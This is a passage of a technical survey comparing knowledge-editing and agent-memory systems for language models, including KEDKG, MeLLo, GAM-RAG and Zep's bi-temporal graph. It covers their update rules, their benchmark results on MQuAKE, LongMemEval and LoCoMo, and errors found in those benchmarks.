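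Tests on questions that depend on dates support this concern. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on TimeQA, HippoRAG 2 scored 42.0%, about the same as plain text retrieval with the same embedding model (41.3%). DyG-RAG, which builds a graph of events anchored in time, scored 51.3% but did worse than plain text retrieval on the three multi-hop sets. Another option is to keep the passages and add a separate step that accounts for time, as RoMem does by reranking the results.

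### Adjusting retrieval from past use: GAM-RAG

HippoRAG 2 doesn't learn from the questions it answers, so if a hundred people ask where the head of Orla Labs was born, it runs the same search a hundred times. Several systems from 2026 try to reuse work from earlier questions. For example, *RAG Without Forgetting* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps adaptations such as expanded queries, which other systems compute for one question and then discard.

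GAM-RAG, a system by Wang and colleagues, attaches what it learns to individual sentences. It builds a graph that links entities to the sentences that mention them, and sentences to their passages, without extracting relations. Each sentence has a memory vector, which starts as the sentence's embedding, and an uncertainty π, which starts at 1. Each sentence also has a second vector and uncertainty for the period it refers to.

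During a search, the program spreads scores from the question's entities to sentences and multiplies each sentence's score by a factor that depends on its memory:

`boost = 1 + (1 − π) × cos(memory, question)`

The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A new sentence has π = 1 and so gets no boost. After the search, a language model judges whether each selected sentence helped answer the question (y = 1) or not (y = 0), and the program updates the memory:

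`K = π ÷ (π + R)`

`new memory = memory + K × (y − cos(memory, question)) × question`

`new π = (1 − K) × π + Q`

R is larger when the judge's verdict is less reliable, and Q is a small constant that keeps π above zero. The gain K makes early updates larger than later ones. With R set to 0.5 and Q ignored, for example, K is 0.67 for the first update, 0.40 for the second and 0.29 for the third. Each update moves a helpful sentence toward the question and an unhelpful one away from it. Wang and colleagues use a larger R for unhelpful sentences, because a sentence that seems useless on its own may still connect two others.

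The test repeated the questions in each set and let the memories build up. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.8% after five rounds, and the average search time fell from 7.4 to 3.1 seconds. Some improvement is unsurprising when the questions are the same, but accuracy also rose from 62.9% to 69.8% on different questions of a similar type, so the system learned something more general about which sentences are useful. On TimeQA, accuracy rose only from 49.5% to 50.3% after two rounds.

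The collections stayed the same throughout these tests, but the update rule could favor outdated sentences when a fact changes. Suppose the sentence about Reyes has correctly answered "Who runs Orla Labs?" for months. Its uncertainty might be 0.1 and its cosine with the question 0.9, which gives a boost of 1.81. The new sentence about Lind gets a boost of 1, so the old sentence's boost is 81% larger only because it used to be right. It would also lose that advantage slowly, since its low uncertainty and the larger R for unhelpful sentences both make the corrections small. The time memory might help if the question and the sentences contain dates, but GAM-RAG turns it off for questions without dates, such as "Who runs Orla Labs?"

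## Keeping corrections in a graph beside the model: KEDKG

KEDKG's graph holds only corrections, stored as triples that are added when facts change. The language model supplies everything else from its weights. *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents the system as an alternative to editing the weights. The graph can stay small because most of the model's knowledge doesn't change.

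### Following a change to its consequences

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, define the task with a change of British prime minister. The edit is (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak), and the question is "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" The answer depends on two triples, and the edit supplies only one of them:

```
Before  (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson)
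        (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson)

After   (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak)   from the edit
        (Rishi Sunak, spouse, Akshata Murty)                from the model
```

The system must therefore switch from the store to the model's memory partway through the question. This works for Sunak because models are trained on text about his family. It would fail for Orla Labs, where the edit would give Tomas Lind as the new chief executive. His birthplace isn't in any model's training data because he is invented, so the system would have to guess or leave the question unanswered. An operator could add (Tomas Lind, born in, Oslo) as a further correction, and the model could then supply Norway. The same problem arises with real companies whenever the new chief executive is little known.

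The MQuAKE benchmark largely excludes this difficulty. Zhong and colleagues built it from chains of two to four Wikidata triples, using 37 common relations and only well-known entities. They kept a chain only if GPT-J, an open model from 2021, could recall every unedited fact in it. ChatGPT then wrote three versions of each question, and a system gets credit if it answers any of the three correctly.

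Most of the edits in the MQuAKE benchmark are invented. In one case, the edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The model is then asked which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is based in. The correct answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is based, to Beijing, but reaching it also requires the unedited fact that Watt worked at the University of Glasgow. The invented edits are in MQuAKE-CF, which has 9,218 cases, and most researchers test on a sample of 3,000 called MQuAKE-CF-3K. A second part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on real changes in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023.

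### What weight editing leaves out

The benchmark exposed a weakness in weight editing. After MEMIT edited GPT-J, the model recalled 96.2% of the new facts when asked directly, but it answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions, down from 40.5% before the edits. Asking it to reason step by step raised the multi-hop score to 11.8%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such methods hard-code a new answer instead of giving the model a fact it can use elsewhere.

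The invented facts contradict much of what a model has learned, so the real changes are a fairer test. The results for GPT-J on MQuAKE-T, with step-by-step reasoning for the two weight editors, were:

| Method | One change at a time | All 1,868 cases at once |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT (weight editing) | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| MEND (weight editing by a second network) | 38.2% | 4.6% |
| MeLLo (external store) | 85.9% | 30.7% |

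GPT-J is an old, weak model, and its successors reason much better. But an external store still has an advantage with newer models. In 2026, Ren and colleagues found that simple retrieval beat every weight editor they tried.

### MeLLo: corrections stored as sentences

MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, keeps each correction as a sentence with an embedding. It answers a question in a loop:

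1. The model writes the first simple question that it needs to answer.
2. It gives a tentative answer from memory.
3. The program fetches the stored sentence most similar to the simple question.
4. The model checks whether this sentence contradicts its answer. If so, it adopts the stored value, and otherwise it keeps its own.
5. The model writes the next simple question or gives the final answer.

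One example question is about the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen. The model first identifies the husband as Jared Kushner. It keeps this answer because the closest correction, that David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron, is irrelevant. It then gives Kushner's citizenship as American, but a correction lists it as Canadian, so the model switches to Canada and answers Ottawa.

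The third step always returns the most similar sentence, even when no correction applies, and that sentence is often the wrong one. When the store held the corrections for a single case, MeLLo with GPT-3.5 found all the necessary ones 88.1% of the time. When it held the corrections for all 3,000 cases, this fell to 59.7%, and accuracy fell from 52.1% to 30.9%.

*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a later audit of the benchmark, gives examples of MeLLo fetching the wrong sentence. (Its lead author is a different Zhong.) Asked who runs Twitter, MeLLo fetched a sentence saying that Steve Jobs was chief executive of CBS, although the store held a correction about Twitter. Asked where the Indian film *Premam* originated, it fetched a sentence saying that Carnatic music came from Poland. The model then continued with the capital of Poland, although nobody had changed any fact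 about the film.

PokeMQA, a system from 2024, adds a separately trained component that judges whether a correction applies to the simple question. It still stores sentences.

### How KEDKG adds and finds a correction

KEDKG stores triples instead, so it can look up a correction by its subject and relation. Adding one takes three steps:

1. A small extraction model turns the sentence into triples. "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins" becomes (Misery, author, Richard Dawkins) and also the reverse, (Richard Dawkins, notable work, Misery).
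2. The program links each entity to its Wikidata entry and stores the entry's other names, so "U.S." and "United States" lead to the same node.
3. It looks for a stored triple with the same subject and relation. If it finds one, it deletes that triple before adding the new one.

Lu and colleagues call a change to an already corrected fact "secondary editing". MeLLo's store would keep both the earlier correction and the new one, and a search could return either.

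To answer a question, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B first splits it into simple questions, all at once. Each question after the first has a placeholder where the previous answer will go. The program then takes them in order:

1. The extraction model lists the entities that the simple question might be about.
2. An entity detector, which is a small text classifier, gives each candidate a score from 0 to 1, and the program takes the highest.
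3. If that entity isn't in the graph, the language model answers from memory.
4. If it is, a relation detector scores each relation stored for the entity. When the best score p is above 0.5, the program passes the stored object to the language model, which words the answer. Otherwise the model answers from memory.
5. The answer fills the placeholder in the next question.

The choice between graph and model comes down to one rule:

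`answer = stored object, if the subject is in the graph and p > 0.5; otherwise the model's own answer`

The exact threshold matters little. Accuracy was 64.2% with a threshold of 0.1, 66.8% with 0.5 and 64.8% with 0.9.

Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of which continent the sport played by Watford F.C., an English football club, originated on. Two corrections in the graph place the origin of association football in Brazil and Brazil in Africa. The graph has nothing about Watford, so the model identifies the club's sport as association football. The graph then supplies Brazil as the sport's country of origin and Africa as Brazil's continent.

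### Where replacement goes wrong

Like Yadav's rule for retiring facts, KEDKG's replacement step works only for relations that take one value at a time. Citizenship, one of MQuAKE's 37 relations, can take several. Suppose the graph records that Dana Reyes is a citizen of Peru, and she later becomes a citizen of Norway but keeps her Peruvian citizenship. The program deletes the fact that she is a citizen of Peru, and the system will answer that she is only Norwegian. Lu and colleagues don't discuss relations that can take several values.

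The reverse triples cause two further problems. A writer can have many notable works, but if a second correction credits Dawkins with another book, its reverse triple deletes the one about *Misery*. If there is no second book and someone corrects the author of *Misery* to Stephen King, the program replaces (Misery, author, Richard Dawkins) but doesn't find (Richard Dawkins, notable work, Misery), because that triple has a different subject. The graph then contradicts itself.

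Replacing a fact also erases its history. Between Johnson and Sunak, Liz Truss was prime minister for seven weeks. If an operator had recorded both changes, the second would have deleted Truss from the graph, and her term would also be missing from a model trained before 2022. Zep, the subject of the next section, keeps the old fact and records when it stopped being true.

If an operator deletes a correction without replacing it, the model may fill the gap with the value that the correction was meant to override. Gaps in Generate-on-Graph's graph carry the same risk. If a post has no holder, the operator has to store an explicit value such as "vacant".

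The operator also needs to review the corrections whenever they change models. Keir Starmer succeeded Sunak in July 2024. A model trained after that date would name Starmer, but a graph still holding the Sunak correction would override its correct answer. If nobody records a change to a fact, the system treats the fact as unchanged.

### Accuracy as corrections accumulate

Lu and colleagues tested KEDKG on MQuAKE-CF-3K, first with only one case's corrections in the graph (one to four facts), then with those of 100 cases, and finally with those of all 3,000. The scores with Llama 2 7B were:

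| Method | One case | 100 cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEDKG | 66.8% | 58.5% | 48.3% |
| PokeMQA | 44.1% | 37.3% | 32.8% |
| MeLLo | 33.6% | 20.0% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT | 15.0% | 9.4% | 2.3% |

These scores count only the final answer, which a system can get right by luck. This is especially likely when the question asks for a continent, since the wrong country may be on the right continent. A system can also get the answer right by copying the new value from a correction. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* that the final answer is the new value in one of the corrections in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases.

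Hop-wise accuracy is stricter because it counts a question only if every intermediate answer is correct too. With corrections from one case, KEDKG scored 63.7% on this measure, close to its 66.8% for final answers, while PokeMQA fell from 44.1% to 30.6% and MeLLo from 33.6% to 9.9%. About seven in ten of MeLLo's correct answers therefore involved at least one wrong step. Such answers may not update if a fact on the path later changes.

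KEDKG's advantage depends on the language model. With GPT-3.5 and only one case's corrections stored, it scored 68.0%, barely ahead of PokeMQA's 67.3%, though it led by nine points in hop-wise accuracy. The fine-tuned question splitter seems to help a weak model more than a strong one. On the real changes in MQuAKE-T, with Llama 2 7B and all the corrections stored, PokeMQA gave slightly more correct answers (74.4% against 71.2%), but KEDKG again led in hop-wise accuracy (66.8% against 60.2%). All of these models are from 2023, and current ones would split questions much better without special training.

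KEDKG's accuracy depends heavily on its two detectors. When Lu and colleagues replaced the entity detector with a general text-similarity model, accuracy with one case's corrections fell from 66.8% to 35.2%. Replacing the relation detector lowered it to 20.0%. A simple question and the short name of a relation often share few words, so text similarity is a poor way to match them.

Turning off replacement made almost no difference when the graph held only one case's corrections, but it lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 41.1% when the graph held every case's corrections. Lu and colleagues attribute this to conflicting edits in the benchmark, but the audit found only one direct conflict, over whether Nintendo or Fiat makes the Ford Mustang. That conflict affects three cases, while the 7.2-point drop amounts to more than 200. Most of the benefit of replacement must have another cause, perhaps duplicate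 triples that the extraction step creates.

### Errors in the benchmark

The audit found a much larger problem than direct conflicts, which Zhong and colleagues call contamination. Each case has its own edits and reference answer, but when the edits for all cases go into one store, an edit from one case can change the correct answer to another. When all 3,000 cases are edited, contamination affects 998 of them.

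One example uses two cases about Helsinki. The first changes the city's official language from Finnish to Black Speech, a language J. R. R. Tolkien invented. The second keeps Finnish as the official language but changes its creator to William Shakespeare, then asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque has its headquarters. The reference answer is Shakespeare. A system that applies every edit finds that the official language is Black Speech and answers Tolkien, which follows from the stored facts but is marked wrong.

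A system that applied every correction perfectly would therefore score only about 67% when all cases are edited:

`(3,000 − 998) ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.67`

Lu and colleagues' case counts show that they used this uncorrected version. KEDKG's 48.3% is therefore closer to the maximum than it looks, and part of its fall from 66.8% comes from errors in the answer key rather than the difficulty of searching a larger graph. The original researchers released a corrected sample in September 2024, but it didn't fix every kind of error.

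Another 672 cases have incomplete questions. One chain runs from Albert Mohler, an American theologian, to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three versions of the question are only about Mohler's own religion. If an edit changes his employer, the question gives no indication that the answer depends on the new one.

Contamination also affects tests of locality, which check whether unedited questions keep their old answers. Editing 100 cases changes the correct answers to 2,013 others. Most earlier studies avoided this problem by testing only the edited cases, so they couldn't detect a system that applies corrections where it shouldn't, as MeLLo did with *Premam*.

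To repair the benchmark, the auditors had Llama 3.1 405B rewrite the questions. They also wrote a program that, when testing a case, hides any edits made for other cases that would interfere with it. The program hides at most a few edits per case, but it works only for external stores, because a weight editor can't hide an edit for one question and restore it for the next. For this reason, they also made a set of 6,334 cases that don't interfere with one another.

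### Training data and test data

Lu and colleagues trained the question splitter and both detectors on MQuAKE-CF and tested the system on MQuAKE-CF-3K. They write that the two sets share no cases, but the audit and the original benchmark paper both describe MQuAKE-CF-3K as a subset of MQuAKE-CF.

KEDKG's appendix largely resolves the discrepancy. Before training, Lu and colleagues removed every case that shared a subject and relation with either test set. The statement is therefore true of the filtered data they used, though not of MQuAKE-CF as published, and the detectors were not trained on the test facts.

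The detectors were trained and tested on the same kind of question, with the same 37 relations and the same style of wording. They were over 99% accurate on held-out questions of this type, but would probably be less reliable in practice because ordinary users phrase questions in many more ways.

PokeMQA shows how much familiar training data can raise a method's score. Its developers trained it on the 6,218 MQuAKE-CF cases outside the test sample. On the auditors' set of 6,334 cases, with Vicuna-7B as the language model, it answered 30.8% of the edited questions in the training portion and 3.3% in the test portion. The test portion was harder, but that explains only part of the drop, since a method with no training fell less, from 62.1% to 44.6%.

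### GWalk and the repeated tests

That untrained method was GWalk, which the auditors developed themselves. Like KEDKG, it keeps corrections as triples and relies on the model for other facts, but it has no fine-tuned parts. The model names the starting entity and turns the question into a list of relations. For a question about the official language of Karl Alvarez's country of citizenship, the list is "citizenship" and "official language". At each step, the program looks for a stored entity with a similar name, then for a similar relation attached to it. If both similarities are high enough, it uses the stored object. Otherwise the model answers from memory.

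GWalk relies on text similarity, which worked badly as a replacement for the detectors in KEDKG. It probably works better in GWalk because GWalk compares one short relation name with another, rather than a whole question with a relation name.

Zhong and colleagues re-ran several methods on the repaired 3,000 cases with all the corrections stored:

| Language model | MeLLo | DeepEdit | GWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
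| Vicuna-7B | 6.8% | under 1% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | under 1% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.3% | 12.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | 5.4% | 66.7% |

DeepEdit constrains each step of the model's reasoning to take account of the edits. The lowest scores probably come from models that failed to follow the prompts' format, so they are weak evidence about the ideas behind MeLLo and DeepEdit. The auditors did not re-run KEDKG, so these results don't show whether its trained detectors would beat GWalk's simpler matching.

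With Llama 3.1 8B and all cases edited, GWalk scored 39.6% on the original benchmark and 71.5% on the repaired one. Removing contamination alone raised the score to 71.4%. This error in the answer key had cut GWalk's score by almost half, so older scores with many edits are a poor guide to how well any of these systems work.

GWalk also did about equally well on edited and unedited questions. With 1,000 cases edited, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 74.6% of the edited ones and 75.3% of the rest, so the corrections seldom affected questions they didn't apply to.

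### Corrections that a search skips

A system can store the right correction and still miss it because it split the question into steps that don't match the stored fact. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, give the example of asking where the First Lady of the United States was born, when the store has a correction saying who the president is. If the model first asks "Who is the First Lady?", nothing in the store matches, and it answers from memory with the wife of an earlier president. To use the correction, the model needed to ask who the president is first.

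Conversely, suppose a correction lists France as the country where the musical work *Danse Macabre* was created. If the model generates a question about who wrote the work, in order to find the writer's country, it never uses the correction.

KEDKG is vulnerable to this problem because it splits the whole question before looking at the graph. Liu and colleagues' system, IRAKE, fetches corrections that resemble the full question before splitting it, and the model picks the most useful one. IRAKE then shows the model the simple question that this correction answers, such as "Who is the president of the United States?", as a hint for splitting the original. If the hints never lead to a correction, IRAKE goes back and tries without them.

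With Llama 3 8B and all corrections stored, IRAKE scored 55.2% on the 2,002 cases that contamination doesn't affect, compared with 36.8% for PokeMQA and 14.3% for MeLLo. Liu and colleagues left KEDKG out of the comparison because it needs fine-tuning. IRAKE scored lower with GPT-4o-mini (46.8%), so the size of the gain depends on the model as well as the method.

### Deriving further corrections: RULE-KE

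Another way to catch the consequences of an edit is to work them out when it arrives. Cheng, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing*, give the example of Tom, who moves from Amazon to Twitter. A system that stores only his new employer may still name Jeff Bezos as his boss. Their method, RULE-KE, applies a rule:

`company(Tom, Twitter) and owner(Twitter, Elon Musk) → boss(Tom, Elon Musk)`

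A program finds such rules in Wikidata in advance and scores each one for reliability. When an edit arrives, RULE-KE looks for rules that contain a similar relation and selects those for which the similarity multiplied by the rule's score exceeds 0.8. It fills in the missing entities from other edits or by asking the language model, then stores the conclusion as an additional edit.

This raised MeLLo's accuracy on MQuAKE-CF-3K from 36.1% to 51.3% with Llama 2 7B when the store held only one case's edits. When it held all the edits, accuracy rose less, from 21.3% to 26.1%. The derived edits make the store about 3.9 times larger, and so harder to search. Accuracy fell slightly on questions that no edit affected.

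The stored triple about Tom's boss is a saved conclusion, so it goes out of date if Twitter changes owners again. To correct it, RULE-KE would have to reason backwards from the company to all its employees. Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning in this direction succeeds less often, because the model has to name the right person among many who fit the description.

### Separate layers: CAPE-KG

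CAPE-KG (Deng, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering*) changes where corrections apply by keeping unedited facts in a base graph and each case's corrections in a separate layer. A simple question goes to the case's layer if it mentions an edited subject or relation, and to the base graph otherwise. When the program can't find the entity but the relation seems to match an edit, it puts the edited triple in the prompt instead of letting the model answer unaided.

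The scores with Llama 2 7B were:

| Method | One case | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| KEDKG | 66.8% | 48.3% |
| CAPE-KG | 78.0% | 78.4% |

Better retrieval and the added base graph account for the eleven-point gain with one case's corrections. The thirty-point gain with all cases' corrections comes mostly from a change in the test. Deng and colleagues assume that an edit applies only to its own case, so CAPE-KG never has to find the right correction among thousands, and the Helsinki edits can't interfere with each other. This assumption matches how the benchmark's answers were meant to work.

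Confining a fact to one case also suits some real uses, such as when two customers of the same service have private facts that should not affect each other's answers. But a change of prime minister applies to every user, and a system that confined it to one case would give the next user the old name.

Keeping a base graph is more complicated than storing only corrections, because unedited facts far outnumber edited ones and somebody has to maintain them. But the system then depends less on the model's memory. With Tomas Lind's birthplace in the base graph, it could answer the Orla Labs question that KEDKG could not.

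### Corrections placed straight in the prompt: Reason-KE

Reason-KE puts corrections directly in the prompt, without a graph or search. In *Robust Knowledge Editing*, Wu and colleagues included the necessary corrections and up to four irrelevant ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to restate the corrections, judge which are relevant, set the others aside, and then reason to an answer.

Reason-KE averaged 90.2% on MQuAKE-CF-3K, well above the scores in KEDKG's tests. The two aren't comparable, because KEDKG had to find its corrections in a graph, while Reason-KE was given them. The result shows that a small model can chain corrections well once it has the right ones, but it is weaker evidence about retrieval. Training on the reasoning was essential. A version trained to give only the answer scored 92.0% when the prompt contained nothing irrelevant, but 38.4% when it contained four irrelevant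 corrections, presumably because the model had learned to copy a value from the prompt.

In a follow-up, *Reason-KE++*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) report that the first model sometimes ignored a supplied correction and relied on what it had learned in training. They added reinforcement learning that rewards correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer, and average accuracy rose to 95.5%. Rewarding only the final answer also improved accuracy, but a measure of the intermediate reasoning fell to 19%. Hop-wise accuracy showed the same gap between right answers and right steps in MeLLo.

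Both scores may be too high. Wu and colleagues built Reason-KE's training data from MQuAKE-CF's 9,218 cases. Like Lu and colleagues, they state that these cases don't overlap with the 3,000 test cases. If they used all 9,218 without a filter like KEDKG's, the training data included every test question and its answer.

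## Recording when each fact held: Zep and its Graphiti graph

KEDKG deletes a fact when a newer one replaces it, so it can't answer questions about the past. Zep keeps the old fact and records when it stopped being true. Zep is a commercial service that gives AI agents a lasting memory of conversations and business records. Graphiti, the company's open-source software, builds the graph that holds these facts and updates it as new messages arrive.

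### Two clocks

Suppose Tomas Lind took over Orla Labs from Dana Reyes on 1 March 2026, but a supplier's AI assistant didn't receive the news until 10 March. On 5 March the assistant addressed a contract to Reyes, which was wrong but matched its records. To find out what went wrong, an operator needs to know both when the job changed hands and when the assistant's memory changed.

The first belongs to valid time, the period when a fact was true in the world. The second belongs to transaction time, the period when the system had the fact on record as current. A store that keeps both is bi-temporal. Yadav traces the idea to a 1985 paper on databases, and the SQL standard has supported it since 2011.

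Recording only one of these times would be misleading. With only transaction time, the memory would show Reyes running the company until 10 March, even though Lind took over on 1 March. If the memory held only valid time, it would show Lind in charge from 1 March, but it wouldn't show that the assistant still lacked this fact on 5 March.

### From a message to a dated link

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe how Graphiti handles a new message. All of them work for the company.

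1. The program stores the original message as an "episode", with the time it was sent. Every fact from the message keeps a link back to the episode.
2. A model reads the message together with the four before it and lists the entities it mentions.
3. The program searches the existing nodes by embedding and by keyword, and a model decides whether each entity is already in the graph. If it is, the model updates the node's name and summary.
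4. A model extracts facts, each linking two different entities.
5. A model works out when each fact became true and, if possible, when it stopped. It uses the message's own date to interpret phrases such as "two weeks ago".
6. The program fetches existing links with similar meanings, and a model checks whether the new fact contradicts any of them. If it does and their periods overlap, the program ends the old link on the date the new one began.

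Fixed Cypher queries write the results to the database, so the model can't invent a new structure for them.

In the fifth step, the model dates facts using simple rules that affect later answers. If a message gives only a year, the model uses 1 January of that year. If it states a fact in the present tense, the model uses the date of the message. If the message "Dana Reyes is chief executive of Orla Labs" were sent in May 2025, the graph would give her a start date in that month and have no chief executive for 2023.

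The sixth step is harder than removing duplicates. A restatement of Reyes's job links the same two nodes as the original, so the program only has to compare it with links between those two. Lind's job links Orla Labs to a different person, so the program has to search more widely, and if it misses Reyes's link, both links stay current. Unlike a fixed replacement rule, a model can recognise that a second office doesn't contradict the first. But Rasmussen and colleagues did not measure how often the model's decisions were right, and every message requires several model calls.

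Like GraphRAG, Graphiti groups entities into communities and summarises each one, but updating the communities takes less computation because a new entity joins the community most common among its neighbours. The communities gradually drift from what a full regrouping would produce, so the operator still has to run one from time to time.

### The Orla Labs rows

Suppose a message of 12 May 2025 says that Reyes has run Orla Labs since 2019. Graphiti would store one link with four dates, two for each clock:

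| Chief executive of Orla Labs | True from | True until | Recorded | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Reyes | 1 Jan 2019 | – | 12 May 2025 | – |

On 10 March 2026, a second message says that Lind took over on 1 March:

| Chief executive of Orla Labs | True from | True until | Recorded | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Reyes | 1 Jan 2019 | 1 Mar 2026 | 12 May 2025 | 10 Mar 2026 |
| Tomas Lind | 1 Mar 2026 | – | 10 Mar 2026 | – |

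A query about the world on date t selects the rows that satisfy this condition, with a blank end date counting as the far future:

`true from ≤ t < true until`

"Who is chief executive?" uses today's date and returns Lind. "Who was chief executive in 2023?" returns Reyes. For 5 March 2026 the condition gives Lind, although the assistant didn't have his name yet. To find out what it did have on record that day, the operator uses the other pair of dates:

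`recorded ≤ t < retired`

This returns Reyes and explains the contract.

### How the dates reach the model

Zep doesn't answer ordinary questions by running such conditions, at least in the version that Rasmussen and colleagues describe. It searches for relevant facts in three ways: by embedding, by keyword, and by following links outward from a node or from recent messages. It then reorders the results and puts the best ones in the prompt as text, with their dates:

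```
Dana Reyes is chief executive of Orla Labs (2019-01-01 - 2026-03-01)
Tomas Lind is chief executive of Orla Labs (2026-03-01 - present)
```

*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), a paper on a rival memory system, criticises Zep for ignoring time during retrieval. The language model has to compare the dates itself, which works only if it receives both the old fact and the new one. One of Zep's optional reordering methods ranks facts higher if people mention them often, which could put a long-serving former chief executive ahead of a new one. Zep now advertises "point-in-time queries" in *Agent memory built for production*, so the current product may filter by date.

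The prompt also includes entity summaries, which have no dates. The message about Lind's appointment mentions Orla Labs and Lind, so the model updates their summaries. If the message doesn't mention Reyes, her summary may still describe her as the company's chief executive.

### Results on two memory tests

The first test, Deep Memory Retrieval, has 500 conversations of up to 60 messages, with one question about each. Zep scored 94.8% with GPT-4 Turbo and 98.2% with GPT-4o-mini. Giving the model the whole conversation scored 94.4% and 98.0%, so Zep answered two more questions correctly with GPT-4 Turbo and one more with GPT-4o-mini. Rasmussen and colleagues themselves call the test inadequate, because the conversations are short and each question covers only a single fact.

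LongMemEval is harder. Its 500 questions each come with a chat history of about 115,000 tokens, and some of the questions are about facts that changed along the way. The table compares Zep with giving the model the full history:

| Question type | GPT-4o-mini, full history | GPT-4o-mini, Zep | GPT-4o, full history | GPT-4o, Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts | 76.9% | 74.4% | 78.2% | 83.3% |
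| Dates and order of events | 36.5% | 54.1% | 45.1% | 62.4% |
| Facts from several sessions | 40.6% | 47.4% | 44.3% | 57.9% |
| User's preferences | 30.0% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 56.7% |
| What the user said | 81.4% | 92.9% | 81.4% | 92.9% |
| What the assistant said | 81.8% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 80.4% |
| All questions | 55.4% | 63.8% | 60.2% | 71.2% |

Zep's prompts averaged 1,600 tokens, and with GPT-4o it took 2.6 seconds to answer instead of 28.9. The evidence on changed facts is much weaker than the overall gain suggests. On the 78 questions in that category, Zep got four more right with GPT-4o and two fewer with GPT-4o-mini. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have trouble understanding the dates. They did not test Zep without its dates, so the results don't show how much either set of dates contributed.

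Newer models have also weakened the comparison. *SodaMem* (Wan, Wu and Lyu, 2026) collects published LongMemEval scores, including 87.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the full history in its prompt. That is well above Zep's 2025 score but reportedly cost $33 per thousand questions. Penfield Labs argues in *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) that LongMemEval now mainly tests how well a model handles a long prompt, since the whole history fits in one. On this test, the best reasons for using a separate memory are speed and cost.

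### The dispute between Zep and Mem0

Mem0 is Zep's best-known competitor. Both companies sell memory products, and each has published comparisons that favour its own.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original Mem0 system, which extracts facts from each exchange and finds the ten most similar facts already in memory. A model then decides whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete an old one or do nothing. A second version uses a graph and marks contradicted links as invalid instead of deleting them.

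Chhikara and colleagues tested Zep and both versions of Mem0 on LoCoMo, a set of ten two-person conversations, each about 26,000 tokens long. They used 1,540 questions, leaving out those designed to have no answer. The better version of Mem0 scored about 68% and Zep 66%. Giving the model the whole conversation scored higher than either, at about 73%.

Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 had set up Zep's product incorrectly, by labelling both speakers as the same user and adding dates to the text of messages instead of using the field Zep provides. The second complaint is plausible, because Graphiti uses the date in that field to work out when facts were true. But Zep's own figure also changed. According to the data-software company Atlan, Zep first claimed 84%, a recalculation on GitHub gave 58.44%, and Zep then settled on 75.14%. That final figure was only about two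 points higher than the result with no memory system.

The two companies still disagree:

| Source of the figures | Test | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues, 2025 | LoCoMo | about 68% | 66.0% |
| Zep, 2025 | LoCoMo | about 68% | 75.1% |
| Mem0, 2026 | LoCoMo | 91.6% | 80% to 83% |
| Zep, 2026 | LoCoMo | 91.6% | 94.7% |
| Mem0, 2026 | LongMemEval | 93.4% | 71.2% |
| Zep, 2026 | LongMemEval | 90.4% | 90.2% |

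For LongMemEval, Mem0 compared its 2026 system with Zep's January 2025 result, which used GPT-4o. Mem0 acknowledges that the test conditions were not identical.

Tests by other researchers don't settle the matter either. *Time is Not a Label* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both products on Deep Memory Retrieval with GPT-5-mini. Using the five highest-ranked results, Mem0 answered 85.8% of the questions correctly and Zep 30.2%, far below the 94.8% and 98.2% that Zep had reported. Li and colleagues were promoting their own system, RoMem, and such a large gap probably reflects the setup more than the product.

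Another problem is that 99 of the 1,540 answers in LoCoMo's answer key are wrong, according to Penfield Labs, so a system that answered every question correctly should score about 93.6%. Zep scored 94.7%, so it must have received credit for some wrong answers. The language model that grades the answers also accepted 63% of the deliberately wrong but on-topic answers that Penfield Labs gave it. Most of those it accepted were vague, and it rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date.

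A model judge does better with ordinary answers. In *REMem* (2026), one agreed with human graders on 93 of 100 LoCoMo answers, and in five of the seven disagreements it accepted a wrong answer. LongMemEval has errors too, including bad arithmetic in its answer key, according to *DolphinBench* (2026). A difference of two or three points on either test therefore means little. LoCoMo is also a poor test of dated links because, as Zep points out, it has no questions designed to test whether a system keeps up with changed facts.

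### Why similarity cannot detect a contradiction

When a new statement arrives, a memory system has to determine whether it repeats a stored fact, contradicts it or adds something new. Treating anything above a certain embedding similarity as a repeat takes the least computation, but it fails because changing one value can alter a sentence less than rephrasing it does. For example, "The timeout is 1800 seconds" and "The timeout is 3600 seconds" contradict each other but differ by only one number.

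Yadav measured this while developing MemStrata, a memory system that uses the fixed rule for retiring facts described in the opening section. The test had 98 pairs of statements:

| Relation of the second statement to the first | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
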